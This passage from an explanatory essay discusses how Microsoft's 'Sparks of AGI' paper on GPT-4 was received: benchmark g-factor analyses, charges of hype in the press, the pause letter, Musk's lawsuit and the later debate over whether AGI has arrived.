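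Bender and Hanna devoted their December 2025 episode to this paper. Hanna noticed that John Carroll, one of the psychologists the theory is named after, had signed the 1994 statement. Raymond Cattell, another of them, had signed it too, and Hanna cited scholars who criticised him for promoting eugenics. The hosts asked what the percentage was a percentage of and why "well-educated" belonged in the definition. They also repeated Bender's construct-validity objection to giving machines tests made for people. Hanna thought splitting intelligence into ten parts did not help if the parts were then added back into one number.

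*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about human tests without the political argument. It finds that the old definition of intelligence as whatever intelligence tests test has been fruitful in human psychology, partly because it is easy to apply, but works poorly as a universal definition, especially for non-human subjects.

The objection is weaker for some rows of the table than for others. Testing whether a model can recall next week what a user taught it today is fairly direct, and a score of zero means much the same for a machine as for a person. It is much less clear that a general knowledge score means the same for both, because a person cannot memorise a large part of the internet.

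A different standard can also lead to the opposite answer. Four researchers concluded in a *Nature* commentary that, "by reasonable standards", generally intelligent artificial systems already exist, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

### General intelligence as a correlation

Psychologists have long used "general intelligence" in a narrower sense than *Sparks of AGI* does. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that the term refers to a correlation between abilities, not simply to having many of them. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying factor, g. In human data, this factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores.

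Whether g is a real mechanism in the brain or only a convenient summary is a separate dispute. Test scores could rise and fall together because the tests draw on overlapping skills, even if no single ability causes them all.

Krakauer looked for an equivalent in language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the scores were missing. Nineteen models had complete results on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and advanced science.

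He then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. After rescaling, each benchmark contributes one unit of variance, so the five together contribute 5. The first component had a variance of 4.50, and its share was therefore

4.50 / 5 = 90%

If the benchmarks had been unrelated, the share would have been about 20%, apart from chance variation. But much of this apparent generality arose because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed this trend over time, the share fell to 77%.

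The "fall" in his title refers to the first component explaining less of the variation among later models. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, it explained 92% of the variation on the five benchmarks. Among seven released between April and September 2024, it explained 77%. For the period from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared, it explained 64% on a set of four benchmarks. Krakauer interprets the decline as a sign that companies had been following the same approach, with larger models and more data, and then began to specialise.

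The 64% figure rests on only four models, too few for a significance test, and Krakauer treats it as descriptive. Seven models per period is also a small sample. The decline could also be due to rising scores rather than specialisation. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the first two periods, and when models score near the top of a test, the differences between them shrink and correlations tend to weaken.

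The evidence for the general factor itself is stronger. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) had already found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variation among 591 models. They preferred to call what it measured "achievement" because the benchmarks seemed to test acquired knowledge much more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

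In this sense of the term, the Sparks experiments could not have detected general intelligence, however well GPT-4 had done. A correlation between abilities shows up only across a population of test-takers, and "Sparks of AGI" studied one model, with ChatGPT for comparison. A strong general factor would not have supported the paper's claim either, because a group of uniformly poor models could produce one if some were slightly better than others at every task. Krakauer would rather researchers put less emphasis on AGI and measured how many separate dimensions the abilities of people, animals and machines have.

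## Press coverage, the charge of hype and the AGI debate, 2023 to 2026

Campaigners cited the Sparks paper almost as soon as it appeared. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if they refused. The letter said that AI systems were "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks", citing the Sparks paper and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 in a footnote. By early May the institute had collected more than 27,000 signatures.

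Both sources came from companies that were selling the model. But the letter's case for a pause relied only on the more cautious part of the paper's claim, because it depended on where AI was heading, not on whether GPT-4 was already generally intelligent. People could also reject the AGI claim and still want a halt. In the essay attacking the Sparks paper, Marcus wrote that if the companies would not be transparent, "we must contemplate shutting these projects down". His reason was that they were releasing powerful but unreliable systems on a huge scale.

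Bender and Hanna disliked the letter as much as the paper. On Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 they called the letter "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that exaggerates a technology's powers and so helps to advertise it. The term fits the letter's phrase "ever more powerful digital minds". But the letter's list of research on AI risks began with a 2021 paper Bender had co-written, which compares language models to parrots.

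### The New York Times article

On 16 May 2023 the New York Times published Cade Metz's *Microsoft Says New A.I. Shows Signs of Human Reasoning*. Metz opened with the egg-stacking answer and called Microsoft the first big technology company to publish so bold a claim. He wrote that either the industry was building something like human intelligence or some of its cleverest people were getting carried away. He warned that claims about AGI could ruin a computer scientist's reputation. He also noted that in 2022 Google had fired a researcher who went further than Microsoft by saying a similar system was sentient, or able to feel.

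Metz's article describes most of GPT-4's successes before it turns to the critics. One is a letter from Mahatma Gandhi to his wife, written in his voice, that supports an electron's campaign for US president. Metz wrote that the answers seemed to show an understanding of subjects as far apart as politics, physics and medicine. The electron letter is very unlikely to be in the training data. The critics were asking whether writing it takes understanding or skill at imitating style, and a newspaper summary of the output can't settle that question.

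Metz described AGI as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. Two days later, Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) quoted the paper's definition, which requires broad abilities, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, "at or above human-level". This standard is easier than Metz's, but GPT-4 still fails it by Bubeck's own account. Axios also grouped the authors with experts who saw a clear path from existing systems to full AGI, rather than those who expected progress to level off. Bubeck was less certain, because he thought planning might require a different kind of system.

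Lee told Metz that he had begun as a sceptic and moved on to "frustration, annoyance, maybe even fear", because he could not see where GPT-4's abilities came from. He also thought people were impressed by the wrong thing, the text it generated, when he found it much better at analysing and judging text. Kamar cautioned about inconsistency.

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed that such systems were powerful but doubted that their text came from anything like human reasoning or common sense. She said everyone anthropomorphises complicated machines, including the people who work on them. She thought it a mistake to keep comparing AI with humans "like some sort of game show competition". If she is right, Lee's fear and Bubeck's astonishment are weak evidence of reasoning, since experts might have reacted the same way to a fluent system that did not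 reason. Her objection also applies to the article's headline.

Metz also reported that Microsoft had reorganised parts of its research labs in response, creating several groups to explore the idea, including one run by Bubeck.

### Whether the paper was publicity

The sharpest criticism in Metz's article came from Sap, who said that big companies were "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". Marcus had made the same charge in March, when he called the paper a press release "masquerading as science" and Bubeck's tweet about it even more self-promotional. He objected to companies presenting their claims with graphs, tables and abstracts, as if independent experts had checked them.

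Talia Ringer, a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, was less critical of the experiments. The paper "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims", Ringer told Wired in April 2023, in remarks the University of Illinois posted under the title *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023). Ringer worried that people who hear that a system is highly intelligent will trust it even when it is deeply flawed. GPT-4's confident but wrong directions to the airport McDonald's show how such trust could mislead people.

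Bubeck and Lee told Metz that they had been unsure how to describe GPT-4's behaviour, and chose "Sparks of AGI" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination. In saying so, they conceded part of the charge of hype, since they picked the title for its effect. They could have used the subtitle, "Early experiments with GPT-4", alone. In the spring of 2023, researchers would have been unlikely to ignore a long paper about an unreleased version of the most powerful language model available.

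Microsoft used the paper for publicity. Microsoft Research started a podcast series with Bubeck as its first guest and an introduction announcing "a phase change for artificial intelligence". But in the same episode he explained at length how badly GPT-4 planned. Companies don't usually promote a product by dwelling on its weaknesses, so his explanation suggests that the authors believed what they wrote and wanted others to investigate it. Neither Marcus in his essay nor Sap in his remarks to Metz offered evidence of what the authors intended.

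Sap and Marcus's criticism of the format is stronger and doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A sincere author can still put an untested conclusion in a title, and many more people will read the title than the section on planning failures. The disclosed weaknesses are a good answer to the accusation of bad faith, but they don't adequately address the complaint that the paper used the authority of science to support a claim that outsiders could not check.

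In 2024 Scientific American cited the phrase "sparks of AGI" and OpenAI's announcement that its next model would be a step on the "path to AGI" as examples of how often the term AGI was turning up. Fortune (2025) reported that some academics regarded many of the companies' claims about AGI as a way to get attention, even when executives combined them with warnings of danger. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, more than three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That result is compatible with the Sparks paper, because a researcher could believe that GPT-4 was a real step towards AGI and also that larger versions of it would never be enough. Bubeck said something close to this in 2023.

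### From "sparks" to "already here"

In November 2023 *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* listed the Sparks paper as an example of the view that current models showed "sparks" of AGI. Its example of the stronger view that they already were AGI was a piece by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the most important parts of AGI had arrived with models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their opening sentence linked to the Sparks paper, as Bender and Hanna (2023) pointed out in *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*. A paper that had called GPT-4 an "incomplete" version of AGI was thus used to support the claim that the "key property of generality" had already been achieved.

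Their main argument compared language models to ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it could be programmed to do many different kinds of calculation, which earlier machines could not. Later computers were better but no more general. Language models, they argued, make simple arithmetic mistakes and invent court cases, but they can attempt almost any task that people can put into words, including tasks nobody trained them for, while older systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue did one thing. On this view, GPT-4's errors show that it was a poor general intelligence, not that it lacked generality.

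Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's comparison with general-purpose computers is a better defence of the Sparks title than the paper's own comparison with human performance, but most people who worry or get excited about AGI have in mind a machine that does things well. The comparison is also looser than it looks. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can provably run any program. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cite a comparable result for neural networks, which can learn to approximate any computable function from examples, but that result concerns what some network could learn and does not show how well a particular model will do on a new task.

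Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also distinguished two kinds of criticism. Some critics insist that an intelligent system must be built in a certain way, for instance by manipulating explicit symbols. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig rejected this, arguing that a good test should be enough and a bad one should be improved. Other critics predict that a certain kind of system will never manage a task, and they are wrong if a model of that kind performs it. Bender's construct-validity objection falls between the two, because she requires no particular design but denies that passing the test shows what people take it to show.

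Bender and Hanna argued that the essay's long list of tasks was padded, because answering questions, writing stories, summarising and explaining are all the same operation for a language model, which receives a string of text and supplies a likely continuation. They are right about the operation, but tasks that share it can still test different skills, just as history and chemistry exams do even though a student writes on paper in both. How different the tasks are depends on how much their correct continuations have in common, and finding that out takes experiments.

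Hanna had a different complaint about the essay's account of history. People once treated Deep Blue's chess as a stand-in for intelligence as a whole, and she thought the builders of MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing infections, had seen it as a general-purpose technology. Researchers only later called such systems "narrow". If so, future readers might call GPT-4 narrow too.

In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) placed the essay in a long tradition of premature announcements. Marvin Minsky apparently thought in the 1960s that a summer's work would solve computer vision. Such failures are a reason to demand more evidence for a new claim, but they don't show that it is false.

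### The paper in Elon Musk's lawsuit

In February 2024 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued it for abandoning what he described as an agreement to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that he asked the court to determine whether GPT-4 was an AGI. According to the complaint, Microsoft's licence covered only technology that OpenAI developed before reaching AGI, so Microsoft would have no right to GPT-4 if it qualified. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been reached.

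Musk's lawyers cited Microsoft's own researchers as evidence, quoting the Sparks paper's sentence about an "early (yet still incomplete)" AGI in a passage reproduced by the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. Elsewhere in the complaint, they dropped both qualifiers and alleged that "GPT-4 is an AGI algorithm". They made this allegation "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believed it but did not know it first-hand. They also said that GPT-4 reasoned better than the average person. The Decoder countered that reasoning was GPT-4's weak point on other benchmarks, such as GAIA.

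The episode is slight evidence that the paper was not calculated marketing. A company thinking mainly of its commercial interests would have had good reason to stop its scientists from suggesting that a product it had licensed might fall outside the licence. But Microsoft may not have thought of that risk.

A federal jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The judge accepted the finding, so the case ended without a ruling on the merits of his claims about broken promises and misused donations (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*). The court also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had aided and abetted OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). The verdict therefore left open whether GPT-4 was an AGI.

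### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

In a February 2026 *Nature* commentary, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, all of the University of California San Diego, renewed the claim that AGI had arrived. Johnson, writing for the university, notes that *Nature* invited the piece. The four were discussing much newer models than GPT-4, but their reasoning resembled Bubeck's. We judge other people to be intelligent from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. According to the summary in Daily Nous, the four thought that AI should be judged the same way, and that current models had already done more than we ask of any individual person.

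They replied to the usual objections. They argued that a system that acts only when asked a question could still be intelligent, like the Oracle of Delphi, and that lacking a body should not matter, because we would credit an alien with intelligence even if it spoke to us only by radio.

Several philosophers were unconvinced. In the comments at Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that the commentary defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, yet dismissed as human-centred bias the view that some of those tasks involve moving about in the world. Tim Maudlin used an old thought experiment about an enormous table listing a suitable reply to every possible input. A machine that used the table would converse perfectly, yet nobody would call it intelligent, so he argued that intelligence can't be defined as good behaviour. He added that what we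 know about a system's origins is relevant evidence. For example, a glance is enough to identify fruit in an ordinary shop, but not if we learn that people have spent years making convincing fakes.

Maudlin's example works against a definition, but it says less about real systems. Prompts of exactly 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 already number

10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

and the visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. No machine could store such a table, so a language model that handles new prompts well must be computing its replies in some more economical way. Maudlin accepted that the table was impossible in practice, and said language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers without being that large. But this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

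Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, answered the commentary with experimental evidence that similar answers can come from different processes. In one study, language models and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings. When the evidence was thin or mixed, however, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident ratings. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues also cited a 1964 experiment by Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland, in which pigeons trained to pick out photographs containing people could do the same with photographs they had never seen. Success on new examples, the feature of the egg and unicorn tests that most impressed Bubeck, can therefore prove little.

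The news study is the more useful of the two because it finds a practical difference. A system that is right as often as a person but can't identify its likely errors needs more supervision. It is less clear whether that rules out general intelligence, since many people are overconfident too.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also discounted reports that language models had solved open problems in mathematics. They said that some of those problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them, and that the solutions mostly recombined known techniques.

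### The 2023 claim in hindsight

The reports were about correct proofs of open problems, including some from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues disputed only what the proofs implied about intelligence. The models may well have recombined known techniques, but much human mathematics does the same.

Bubeck had named discovering new knowledge as a frontier that GPT-4 had not reached. Later language models reached it, which is good evidence that GPT-4 was an early step toward AGI. In 2023 Marcus wrote that he did not think GPT-4 had much to do with AGI, a view that is harder to maintain now that its successors do research mathematics. Still, calling GPT-4 an early step was fairly safe. Its less capable predecessors were early steps in the same sense, and establishing that did not require a 154-page paper.

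The claim that GPT-4 was itself generally intelligent has held up less well. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of them. Two and a half years earlier, *Sparks of AGI* had called GPT-4's performance "strikingly close" to that of people. That judgment was based mostly on short answers, and an assistant can be excellent at those but unable to finish a paid job.

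Someone who defines general intelligence by breadth alone, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did, can still say that GPT-4 had it. But an employer would learn very little from that label, because a system can meet the definition and still fail 39 out of 40 paid projects.
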